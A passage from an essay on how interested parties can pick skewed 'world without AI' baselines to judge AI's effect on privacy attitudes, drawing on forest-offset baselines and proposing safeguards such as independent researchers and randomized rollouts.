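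| Party | Claim | Convenient figure without AI | Apparent effect of AI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI company accused of weakening privacy | Its assistants changed little | 59% | 1 point |
| AI company selling privacy tools | Its tools made people more careful | 72% | −12 points |
| Critic of AI | AI has corrupted the public | 35% | 25 points |
| Government that wants data collection by default | The public's support is its own | 60% | None |
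| Government that wants to restrict assistants | Assistants produced the support | 40% | 20 points |

A company accused of weakening privacy benefits from a baseline close to today's values, because its effect then looks small. Its critics benefit from a baseline based on an idealised past in which people guarded their data. Like the forest developer, a company selling privacy tools takes credit for preventing something, so it benefits from exaggerating what would otherwise have happened. A government could switch baselines when its policy changes.

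Interested parties can draw a skewed baseline without lying. A critic who remembers a time of greater privacy may sincerely believe that 2036 without AI would have been like it, just as some offset developers may have truly expected past forest clearing to continue. The critic's figure therefore needs the same checks as the company's.

### Which safeguards carry over to values

Researchers could show that the forest baselines were exaggerated because unprotected forests still existed, and satellites had recorded what happened to them in the same years. With dozens of projects to study, errors in individual estimates also partly cancelled out. By 2036, there may be no society without AI to observe, and people who avoid chatbots are a poor control group because AI still affects the people around them. Researchers might therefore never detect an exaggerated baseline for values.

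Tonnes of carbon dioxide are a common unit, like money in damages cases, and nearly everyone in the market agrees that fewer are better. People have no such agreement on whether more or less acceptance of the privacy trade is better.

Some safeguards would still help. A regulator could appoint researchers with no stake in the result and pay them the same whatever they find. The researchers should commit in advance to one method as well as one description of the world without AI, because the freedom to choose among methods contributed to the problems with the forest offsets.

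Comparing outcomes afterwards also works for a feature that reaches some regions late. The regulator should pick those regions at random, because the company may launch first where it expects opinion to move in its favour, or hold the feature back where it expects trouble. Researchers can then apply Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues' test. In the earlier example, writing suggestions in an email service had an estimated effect of 3 points. Researchers would calculate how strong a hidden difference between the regions would have to be, compared with age or income, to produce that effect by itself.

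Deliberately low baselines are harder to adapt to value change. In a carbon market, a low baseline is cautious because it guards against paying for cuts that never happened. With values, raising the baseline from 52 to 56 percent protects a company from exaggerated blame, while lowering it to 48 protects the public from influence that would otherwise go unnoticed. Courts can resolve uncertainty against a proven wrongdoer, but if nobody has done wrong, either adjustment would favour one side, and publishing the whole range would be fairer.
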